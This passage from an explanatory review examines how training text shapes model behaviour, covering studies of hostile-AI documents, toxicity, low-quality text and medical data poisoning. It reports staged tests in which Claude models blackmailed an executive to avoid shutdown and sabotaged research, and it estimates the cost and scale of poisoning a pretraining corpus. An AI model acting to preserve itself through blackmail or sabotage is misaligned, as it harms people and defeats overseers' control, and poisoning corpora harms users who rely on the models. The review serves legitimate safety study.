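| Alignment upsampled (about 1%) | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues conclude that ordinary text about AI makes models less aligned, because removing it lowered the rate on both sets of questions. The extra hostile documents added six points on the questions they matched and none on the others. The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to the Textbook questions.

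### What the rates can show

A model that guesses at random on a two-option question picks the harmful action half the time. The unfiltered model's 45% is slightly better than guessing, and the 51% of the model with extra hostile text is indistinguishable from guessing. If a model reliably picks the safe action on a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, its misalignment rate is (1 − *k*)/2. Rates of 45%, 31% and 9% then correspond to *k* values of 10%, 38% and 82%. On this reading, the unfiltered model has no settled preference on most questions and has not learned to be hostile. But a model with strong preferences in both directions could also average 45%, so the rate alone is not enough to tell which is true.

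Favouring an option because of its position can also push a model's rate towards 50%. A model that always picks the first action scores exactly 50% once the team averages over both orders, whatever it has learned about AI. The unfiltered model had the strongest such bias, so part of the gap between it and the filtered model may reflect confusion about the format.

Another problem with blaming hostile portrayals is that the filter removed almost everything about AI, good and bad, so the filtered model's lower misalignment rate cannot be attributed to their absence alone. The team designed the filter to miss as little as possible, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. It removed any document that mentioned OpenAI, HAL 9000 or large language models, and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". Neutral technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks"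 were among its most common triggers. It also removed a report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI.

Another test suggests that the filtered model was not simply better behaved. Tice and colleagues gave the base models a personality questionnaire, and the filtered model chose answers associated with psychopathy and similar traits more often than the unfiltered one. The team argues that a model trained on almost no text about AI has learned little about how an AI should behave, so its answers drift towards chance. That is plausible, but the same lack of knowledge should have pushed its misalignment rate towards 50%, and the rate fell to 31% instead. Perhaps the filtered model drew on what it had learned about good conduct in people, which would help more with some questions than with others, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

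The extra documents included thousands for each Article question, so a good score on those questions partly reflects rehearsal. The 6% on the Textbook questions is better evidence, because no document matched them. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and the safe option is usually easy to recognise. GPT-5.2 picked the harmful action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A small model could therefore do very well by learning one general rule, that an AI picks the safe-sounding option. Developers would welcome a model that followed this rule, but short multiple-choice questions don't show whether it would do so throughout a long task.

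Less closely matched text worked far worse, even in a larger amount. In a side experiment, the team used about 880 million tokens of fiction with positive AI characters, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a cheerful and steadfast AI companion, and compared it with roughly 500 million tokens of targeted documents. Much of a story is scenery and plot, and a model of this size may not be able to connect a loyal companion on a raft with a decision about shutting down an AI system. If so, stories about evil robots should also have much less effect than targeted documents.

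The amounts are also large in absolute terms. The misalignment upsampled model trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of hostile documents, roughly 13,000 times as much text as in the 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues. Their 1% share of all text also understates how prominent they were. Few ordinary web pages describe an AI deciding whether to deceive its developers, so the added documents probably outnumbered the natural ones on that subject many times over. The experiment doesn't show what a few hundred such documents would do, and it provides no evidence that they would do much.

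The team could afford to train each model only once, at about $35,000 per model, and it reused pretraining from an earlier project for the unfiltered model. Without repeat runs, we can't know how much of a difference is due to chance. The drop from 45% to 9% is surely too large for chance to explain, but the rise from 45% to 51% may not be.

### After post-training

The team then gave every model the same post-training, which was 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference tuning. They left out reinforcement learning, which most leading developers now use. They also tested two models that received hostile documents only late in training. One received about 500 million tokens of them during midtraining. The other received the same amount at the very end, as half of an extra billion tokens of training.

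The table gives rates on the Article questions. The post-trained models had no system prompt, an instruction a developer places before the conversation.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Hostile documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Hostile documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Hostile documents at the very end | 73.5% | 45.7% |
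| Documents about well-behaved AI throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |

After post-training, the model with hostile documents throughout its training behaved better than both the unfiltered and the filtered models. This held on both sets of questions and under all three system prompts the team tried. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training, as other researchers have found with toxic text. The result contradicts the simplest version of the theory, in which more text about hostile AI always makes an assistant more hostile. The team also could not explain why the same model's misalignment rate had fallen substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while it was still being trained on hostile documents at the same rate.

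The best evidence of harm comes from the models that received hostile documents late. Before post-training, they picked the harmful action on about 60% and 68% of the Textbook questions, well above chance, so they had acquired a preference for it that extended beyond the scenarios in the documents. After post-training, they still picked it more often than the unfiltered model did, by 6 to 11 points on the Article questions, depending on the system prompt, and by about 3 to 10 points on the Textbook questions. But their rates had fallen below 50%, so they no longer preferred the harmful action overall.

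These two models trained on only about a tenth as much hostile text as the model that had it throughout training, yet they behaved much worse. The timing of the hostile text predicts this result, but the number and share of harmful tokens do not. Timing may matter because little ordinary text came afterwards to dilute what the models had learned.

This partly supports the AI Futures Project's objection. Hostile text did lasting damage only when the team concentrated it near the end of training, and a developer is unlikely to do that by accident. But the damage also persisted through substantial post-training, which should have removed it if the objection were fully right. Most of the safety examples in that post-training concerned toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception or the pursuit of power, so it was not aimed at the problem. This mismatch may explain why the model trained on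 documents about well-behaved AI got slightly worse, from 9% to 13%. Its advantage over the unfiltered model still remained large and barely changed when the team fine-tuned the models further on code and multiple-choice questions.

The most relevant comparison for ordinary web text is between the unfiltered and filtered models after post-training, when the unfiltered model was still 4 to 13 points worse, depending on the questions and the system prompt. This difference is real if it holds up in repeated runs, but other training choices matter more. The 7 billion parameter version of Olmo 3, which trained on more than ten times as much text and had fuller post-training, had a misalignment rate of 15% on the same Article questions without a system prompt. That was within two points of the model trained with added documents about well-behaved AI throughout, although Olmo 3 had no such documents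 added.

### Claude and the blackmail test

The most famous behavior that people have attributed to text about evil AI comes from a staged test by Anthropic. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave each model control of a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to protect its goal, so the figure doesn't indicate how often Claude would blackmail anyone in normal use.

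In May 2026 Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which described how it had changed Claude's training and considered three explanations for what had gone wrong. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally encouraged blackmail. Some other part of post-training, such as training in technical skills, might have caused bad conduct as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems act.

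Researchers now think Claude's behavior in the blackmail test was largely due to a mismatch between its safety training and the test. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the test has the model act on its own using software tools. On this account, Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

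Some of their experiments support this view. In a related test, where the model can sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This would fit if safety training had tied good behaviour to a particular character without changing what the model predicts other AIs will do. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the character can't be the whole explanation.

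The team then tried to change those expectations. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AI behaving well, then gave it ordinary chat training. The model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories, even though the stories did not involve blackmail or resemble the tests. A larger set that combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

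Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like those in three misalignment tests. This reduced its average misalignment rate on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also had the AI explain its values and reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient dataset achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens, using only conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used methods like these, scored zero on the blackmail test and the others run with it.

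These results show that Anthropic found training that works, and that text about AI can change how Claude acts in situations the text doesn't describe. The claim about where the blackmail came from is an inference. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but they did not remove science fiction from Claude's pretraining data or trace the behaviour to particular documents. The success of the stories doesn't show that science fiction was the cause, since good examples could improve a model whatever had made it misbehave. Training also worked with advice conversations, in which the person asking for help faces the dilemma rather than the AI.

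The case against the other two explanations is also weaker than it looks. The team argues that if post-training had caused the blackmail, more post-training should have made the models' behavior worse, but it kept improving during reinforcement learning. However, that experiment used only tasks aimed at making models harmless, so it provides little evidence about whether the training that builds technical skill had caused the problem.

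Even if Claude did fall back on pretraining, it may not have learned blackmail from stories about AI. In thrillers about people, a cornered character often discovers a rival's affair, and a model could have learned from those stories that blackmail follows. To find out, researchers could train two versions of Claude that differ only in whether their pretraining data includes fiction about hostile AI, give both the same post-training, and run the blackmail test on each. Tice and colleagues have come closest so far by training a model on filtered data, but the model was too small to carry out the blackmail test, and the filter removed neutral text about AI as well as hostile text.

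## The view that exposure to bad text does not settle how a model behaves

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the model with hostile documents throughout its training behaved better after post-training than the models without them. Some researchers would expect this result because they argue that a model trained on bad text learns to recognise it as well as produce it, and that post-training can use this recognition to suppress the behaviour. The model's final behaviour would then depend on how much bad text there was and what training came after it. Most of the evidence concerns toxic text (insults, hate and threats), and an influential early study of such text suggested the opposite.

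### Toxic output from harmless prompts

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was a base model trained on English web text. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues measured how often it and four other models wrote toxic text. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each in half, and had the models continue the first half. A commercial classifier called Perspective API estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic, and the team counted a continuation as toxic if it scored at least 0.5.

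When given 25 attempts per prompt, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the harmless ones. The 48% is high partly because each prompt got 25 attempts. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk *p* on each attempt, 1 − (1 − *p*)^25 = 0.48, so *p* is about 2.6%.

The team found what they considered non-negligible amounts of toxic text in GPT-2's training data. To see how much training text matters, they continued the model's pretraining on about 150,000 web documents, either toxic or non-toxic. The table shows how often each version wrote something toxic at least once in 25 attempts.

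| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| After more non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| After more toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

This is strong evidence that a base model's default output follows its training text, at least when the last stage of training uses only one kind of text. But context still mattered, since the version trained on more toxic text was less toxic after a harmless prompt than with no prompt.

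Gehman and colleagues also tried something close to teaching GPT-2 to recognise toxic text. They labelled documents as toxic or non-toxic, trained the model further on both kinds, and put the non-toxic label in front of each prompt. The toxicity rate on harmless prompts fell only from 48% to 44%, so training a model on labelled examples of both kinds evidently doesn't always make it much less toxic.

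All these figures depend on the classifier, which agreed with the researchers' judgements on 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output. Such classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity or uses African American English. They are also poor at detecting stereotypes and dialect prejudice, which a model can express politely.

### What filtering costs

Developers commonly remove toxic text before pretraining. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that models trained on text filtered this way were worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most of the subject areas tested.

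Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suggest that filtering makes the training text less varied, which could explain the weaker answers. They also suspect that filtering might make a model harder to correct after pretraining, because the model would represent toxicity poorly.

### Adding 4chan posts to clean text

Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on clean and toxic text. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text came from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The researchers kept the clean text at about 20 billion tokens and added enough posts to raise the toxic share from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%. If they had replaced clean text instead, they could not have told whether any damage came from the toxic text or from the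 loss of clean text. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

The base models became more toxic as the share of toxic training text rose from 0% to 20%, but their general abilities hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, accuracy was 31.2% with no toxic text, 32.8% at a 20% share, and 31.4% at 25%. The models also became steadily better at judging whether a passage was toxic.

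Both sides would predict the results so far. The new part of the study is about how a model represents toxicity internally, and whether developers can use that representation to make the model less toxic.

### Entanglement and probes

As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and researchers have found that models often represent a feature, such as "this text is toxic", as a direction in that space. A model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so some of the directions have to lie close together. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature *i* as

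*E*ᵢ = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other features *j*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. The product is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so entanglement is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

Suppose three features lie in the same plane. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are only 20 degrees apart and the third is roughly at right angles to both, the two close features each have an entanglement of 0.94 and the third has one of about 0.17. In the second case, a developer could change the third feature with little effect on the others, but changing either of the close features would also change the other.

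The team first tested the idea on a tiny network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. When four of the patterns were rare in the training data, they were more entangled than the rest. As the team added examples of these four, their entanglement dropped towards the other patterns' average of about 0.8. In a model trained on filtered web text, toxicity might be a similarly rare and badly entangled feature.

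Nobody can list all the features of a real language model, so the team used linear probes instead. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and labels the text toxic if the total passes a threshold. If such a simple rule works well, the model must already represent toxicity in a fairly clear way. The researchers ran 8,960 passages that people had rated for toxicity through the model and trained one probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They tested the probes on passages that had not been used to train them.

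On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% toxic text than in the clean model. But the model trained on toxic text had more heads with very accurate probes, and these are the heads that matter for steering. This is consistent with lower entanglement, though the team did not measure entanglement in Olmo-1B itself.

### Steering a model away from toxicity

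Activation steering changes a model's activations while it generates text, without changing its parameters. The team picked 30 attention heads and shifted their activations away from the toxic direction at every token. In simplified form, an activation *x* becomes *x* − *αv*, where *v* is the toxic direction and *α* is the strength of the steering. This also moves the activation along any other feature *w* by *α*(*v* · *w*), so if the toxic direction overlaps with a useful feature, steering damages that feature too.

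The table compares the clean model with the model trained with 10% toxic text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and are based on responses to prompts from two collections, Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts. Loss, the average next-token penalty on ordinary web text, measures how much a treatment has damaged the model in general.

| Treatment | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
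|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
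| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained with toxic text was clearly more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after any of the treatments. Among the steered models, toxicity was lowest when toxic text made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level.

The advantage is less consistent than it appears in the rows, because the same strength of steering did more damage to the model trained with toxic text (the 10% model). Strong steering raised its loss to 3.23, almost doubling its perplexity on ordinary text. It is fairer to compare the models at similar losses, such as 2.85 for the 10% model with medium steering and 2.88 for the clean model with strong steering. At those settings, the 10% model was far less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts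 (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage is more convincing with gentler steering, because weak steering made it less toxic on both tests than medium steering made the clean model, and at a lower loss.

Few developers rely on steering to make an assistant polite, so the last two rows of the table are more relevant to real products. The benefit after supervised fine-tuning was under three points on either test. After preference tuning it was 11 points on Toxigen and almost 17 on RealToxicityPrompts, and a 15% toxic share worked about as well as 10%. Preference tuning hardly changed the clean model. Perhaps preference tuning, like steering, works only when the model has a clear representation of toxicity.

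Li and colleagues also attacked the models with an automated search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack worked on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 10% model. With only 200 requests, that gap could easily be chance. Without steering, the attack worked on about 80% of requests for both models.

### How far the result extends

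The study shows that more toxic text in pretraining can lead to a less toxic model after treatment, but it is much weaker evidence about what to put in a corpus. Olmo-1B is tiny by current standards, and in the study it trained on about 20 billion clean tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3. All the toxic text came from one forum with a very distinctive style. A model may easily separate such posts from other text, but it might be less able to separate hateful text written like a newspaper column.

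The shares of toxic text were also very large. At 10%, the corpus held roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan posts, about 5,000 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a small amount of toxic text is helpful or harmful. The researchers call 25% exaggerated and advise developers to find the best share by experiment.

No independent team appears to have published a replication, but some related results are consistent with the original finding. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats from pretraining produced models that stayed ignorant of the subject even after tampering. It contrasts this with work by Li and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues, in which filtering gave no such lasting protection against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues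 speculated that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. The difference may also have a simpler cause, since a model is unlikely to work out a laboratory method it has never seen but can put together an insult from ordinary words.

Tice and colleagues found that filtering added little in their setting too. Once a base model had trained on documents about well-behaved AI, removing the other text about AI brought at most marginal improvements. They judged these not worth the trouble and the risk of losing useful text.

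*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples, reports a contrary result. Its developers trained three models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, both on harmless examples alone and with a small proportion of unsafe ones added. The added examples increased unsafe behaviour for all three models on all three tests. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 32% to 40.7% on one test, from 62% to 86% on another, and from 56% to 60% on the third.

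This is consistent with Li and colleagues, whose untreated models also got worse. *DATE-LM* found harm in models that had just trained on the unsafe examples, while the 4chan study found a benefit only after a treatment aimed at toxicity. A developer who adds toxic text and then skips the treatment or does it badly gets a worse model.

### Training on viral tweets

Text can also be bad without being abusive. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether trivial social media posts make a model less capable, an effect some people fear they have on human readers. They further trained four post-trained models on posts from Twitter (now X), then briefly fine-tuned them on instructions.

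The team defined junk in two ways. The first covered any tweet of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, replies and shares. The comparison tweets had more than 100 tokens and no such engagement. Under the second definition, a language model sorted tweets into sensational or superficial ones and thoughtful ones. Each dataset had about 1.2 million tokens, and the models went through it three times.

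These are Llama 3 8B's scores for different shares of viral tweets under the first definition, with the long, unpopular tweets making up the rest. A high score is good on the first two tests and bad on the last two.

| Test | 100% viral | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0% | No tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with reasoning | 57.2 | 64.1 | 69.3 | 71.2 | 72.1 | 77.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 71.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 93.9 |
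| Risk on harmful instructions | 88.8 | 90.6 | 89.0 | 68.6 | 68.0 | 61.4 |
| Psychopathy questionnaire | 75.7 | 74.1 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 39.7 | 2.2 |

When the models failed the science questions, they had usually answered without reasoning first. Under the second definition of junk, the damage to reasoning and long-text scores almost disappeared once a fifth of the tweets were thoughtful.

The team then tried to repair the model trained only on viral tweets. Further training on clean web text helped less than fine-tuning on instructions. Fine-tuning on 50,000 instruction examples, with nearly five times as many tokens as the tweets, recovered most of the loss on long texts but little of the loss in reasoning. The model still did worse than the original by 9 points on long texts (down from 23), 17.3 points on science questions (down from 20) and 17.4 points on harmful instructions (down from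 27).

### Objections to "brain rot"

Fortune (2025) reported that junk brought out a model's "darkest traits", including psychopathy, but noted that the study had not yet been peer reviewed. The personality result is the weakest part of the study. Llama's psychopathy score had already risen from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on the long, unpopular tweets, while the other three models scored 12.2 or lower after training only on viral tweets. Llama's increase was unusual and doesn't appear to be a general effect of junk.

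The dose-response figures also don't show harm from a small share. Llama scored almost the same with 20% viral tweets as with none, and the large drops came at 50% and above. The tweets were the only text in a stage that came after all the model's original training, much like the late hostile documents in the study by Tice and colleagues. If they had been spread through Olmo 3's pretraining, their 1.2 million tokens would have made up about 0.00002% of the text.

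Some of the damage came from further training of any kind. After the same amount of training on C4, the clean web text that Li and colleagues used, Llama's score on science questions fell from 77.2 to 66.6, about half the drop that viral tweets caused. Its score on long texts fell only from 93.9 to 90.3, so the damage there came mostly from the tweets. Much of that was due to length, since choosing tweets by length alone gave a gap of 17 points between short and long ones. Popularity also had its own effect, especially on reasoning, where choosing tweets only by popularity gave a bigger gap than choosing them only by length.

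The learning rate mattered at least as much as the junk. When Xing and colleagues cut it to a tenth, the model trained only on viral tweets scored 87.6 on long texts instead of 71.0, although it also learned the tweets less well. When they raised it tenfold, even the model trained on the long, unpopular tweets fell to 40.3. Models trained on junk still did worse than those trained on the comparison tweets at every learning rate, so the kind of text made a real difference, but the size of that difference depended heavily on how they trained the model.

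### Low-quality text from the start of training

A very different experiment found that large models can benefit from poor text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models from scratch on samples of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and on filtered versions of the same samples. They measured the models' loss on cleaner collections, such as educational web pages.

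With a sample of 670 million tokens, the smallest model, at 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough. This is partly because filtering left less text to train on. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so the model had to train on the same text repeatedly.

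To find the limits of this tolerance, the team added documents with their words in random order. Any amount of this text made the smallest model worse, but the 330-million-parameter model did better with it than without it, even when there was several times as much scrambled text as text in the original sample. A shuffled document still shows that "France" and "Paris" tend to occur together.

A simplified example suggests why a model's size matters. Suppose a linear model with *r* independent components has to learn several tasks, some useful and some junk, whose inputs do not overlap. The tasks have strengths *σ*₁, *σ*₂, …, in decreasing order. The model's lowest possible error is the unavoidable noise plus the sum of *σ*ⱼ² over every task after the *r*-th. With enough components, that sum is zero and junk does no harm. With too few, strong junk tasks take up components that would otherwise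 go to weaker useful tasks. Entanglement similarly arises when a model has too little capacity to keep different things separate.

The model must also be able to distinguish which kind of text it is processing. Mohri and colleagues found that the benefit of the scrambled documents disappeared when a model had to predict the first token of a document, before any text showed whether the document was scrambled. They expect false text to be harmful for the same reason. If enough documents state in ordinary prose that the capital of France is Copenhagen, the model will learn the wrong capital, because nothing in their style separates them from the true ones.

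The team measured loss and gave its models no post-training, so these results don't show how an assistant would behave. The team estimates that training on all of Common Crawl would beat training on a standard filtered version only at around 10^30 calculations, about 2,000 times its estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. Below that scale, filtering out low-quality text should still help.

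The three views disagree about whether harmful text changes a model's answers when no trigger is present, whether training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct makes it behave badly in other ways, and whether these effects persist after later training.

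## Whether false or slanted text changes answers without a trigger

The best-known experiment on false text found harm when that text made up only 0.001% of the training tokens. This is surprising given the earlier counting example, which implies that a few hundred false documents should hardly matter on a subject with a million genuine ones. A backdoor's trigger appears in no clean text, whereas a false claim about vaccines can be offset by everything else in the corpus about vaccines.

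### False medical articles in The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular open collection of pretraining text. They chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, The Pile contains over 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The team attacked ten topics in each field and kept the others as controls. For each attacked topic, they used GPT-3.5-turbo to write 5,000 articles that read like medical research but gave dangerous advice.

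The team then trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, on about 31 billion tokens each. They trained one on clean text only. In the training text for each of the other six, false articles about one field made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens. In a further experiment on vaccines, they cut the share to as little as 0.001%. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens.

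These were all base models, so the team gave them openings to complete, such as a vaccine's name followed by "safety" or "dangers". Reviewers judged whether the completions were harmful. The models trained on 0.5% or 1% false text wrote more harmful text than the clean model, both about the attacked topics and about other medical topics.

At 0.001% of the training data, the attack on a 4 billion parameter model took 2,000 articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the researchers as reporting a 4.8% increase in harmful content. They presumably mean percentage points, because they describe this as the smallest dose with a statistically significant effect. A relative increase of 4.8% would raise a rate of 10%, for example, to about 10.5%, a change too small to detect from a few hundred passages.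 TechSpot reports over 7% wrong answers at the same share, but that figure is hard to interpret without the clean model's rate, because a small base model makes medical mistakes anyway.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, although Tangermann wrote that a model "falls apart" at this dose. This is worrying because a developer who relied on those tests would have noticed nothing. A base model this small probably guesses at many exam questions, so poisoning may not have been able to lower its scores much. The researchers worked only with small models that they had trained themselves, although NYU Langone, their own institution, wrote that they had injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

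Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies. They told the model to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied a relevant research abstract with each prompt, and fine-tuned a model on about 16,000 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful text the models produced. The first two were weak tests because a base model has not been trained to follow instructions or use supplied material.

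A check on the model's output worked better. GPT-4 breaks an answer into simple statements, such as "aspirin may treat headache". A program then looks for each statement's closest match in a knowledge graph of 416,302 relationships between medical concepts, and flags the statement if the graph doesn't contain it. This caught 91.9% of harmful passages, but about a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless. The check would also tend to flag true findings newer than the graph.

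### A small share of the corpus can be a large share of a subject

The 0.001% figure compares the vaccine articles with all of The Pile, including its computer code, court opinions and film subtitles. Very little of that text is relevant to a claim about vaccines. The calculation in the counting example also works with shares of the corpus. If planted text has a share *m* and genuine text on the same subject has a share *s*, then *m* / (*m* + *s*) of the text on that subject is planted. The 60 medical topics appear in 4.5% of documents, or about 0.075% per topic if few documents mention more than one. Planted text at 0.001% of the corpus would then be about 1.3% of the text on an average topic. If genuine text about an obscure drug made up only 0.001% of the corpus, the same amount of planted text would make half of the text about that drug false.

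By the same rough estimate, the larger attacks were large relative to the genuine text on their topics. Genuine documents on ten average topics would make up about 0.75% of The Pile, which is less than false articles at 1% of all tokens.

The vaccine result is stronger than this calculation predicts. If vaccines were an average topic, false articles would have made up about 1.3% of the text on them, yet harmful content rose by 4.8 points. The prompts may explain the gap. Many genuine documents mention a vaccine only in passing, and few would follow naturally from a prompt about its dangers. False articles would make up a much larger share of the text that does. The calculation doesn't explain the harm on topics that nobody attacked, though. On those topics, the models must have generalised, perhaps by learning that text in the style of a medical paper often gives bad advice.

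Alber and colleagues assumed that an attacker needs a constant share of the training text. They estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, 20 times as many for 20 times as much text. This is an extrapolation, since they did not train such a model. But for a false claim, assuming a constant share is more natural than assuming a constant count, because a larger web crawl also includes more genuine pages about vaccines.

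An attack that needs a constant share can still be cheap. Poisoning 0.001% of Olmo 3's pretraining text would take about 118,000 articles of the same length and cost roughly $300. Getting them into the corpus would be much harder. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents and about 90 million to place 118,000. Someone who published the articles on their own websites might have a higher or lower success rate, but would still need to place about 118,000 documents for a constant share, compared with 250 for a constant count.

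True statements might also have some advantage over false ones, because they fit better with everything else the model has learned. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this with models of up to 86 million parameters, trained on an even mix of correct and incorrect solutions. When the incorrect solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the models showed no preference for the truth. They favoured the correct answer in 43.5% to 48.8% of comparisons, and the shortfall from 50% came mostly from differences in answer length. When the errors were random, the models did come to favour correct answers. This suggests that many pages repeating the same falsehood are more dangerous than many unrelated mistakes. But the models were tiny, and the false rule was as common as the true one, which is rare on the web.

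### A false answer and a false decision

Most experiments test the effect of false training text by asking the model about the false claim. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, also measured what happens when a decision depends on the answer. They further trained eight open models on text containing false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For each model, they trained a matched control on the same text with the true capitals. With 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons.

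The decision test was a guessing game with eight city cards. A program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four of the cards, then picked the card that best fitted the answers. Only four of the questions covered one of the true and false capitals without the other. The false capital could win only if at least three of those four answers favoured it, or if two did and it won a tie-break. A slight or inconsistent preference for the false capital would therefore rarely change which card the program picked.

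The program picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than in the control games. Other mistakes increased too. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the program picked the right card in 88.1% of games after truthful training and 61.7% after false training, but picks of the false capital accounted for only about 10 points of that drop. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the best match may be a third city.

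Asking a model directly can also fail to reveal the damage. With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its pick changed from the true capital to the false one. In those cases, the false training had almost erased the model's preference for the true capital but had not reversed it.

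Comparing 500 statements with 1,000 shows that the amount matters, but not whether the effect depends on the number of false statements or their share of the training text. The false statements also replaced the true ones at this stage, so little contradicted them except what the models had learned in pretraining. Hundreds of repetitions late in training can therefore reverse a very common fact, but the same number might not do so if scattered through a web crawl full of pages about Paris.

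The truthful controls also helped measure general damage. One model scored 4.4 points lower on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam used in the 4chan study, after training on false capitals, but it scored almost as low after the same training on true capitals. The falsehoods accounted for only about 0.3 points of the drop, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

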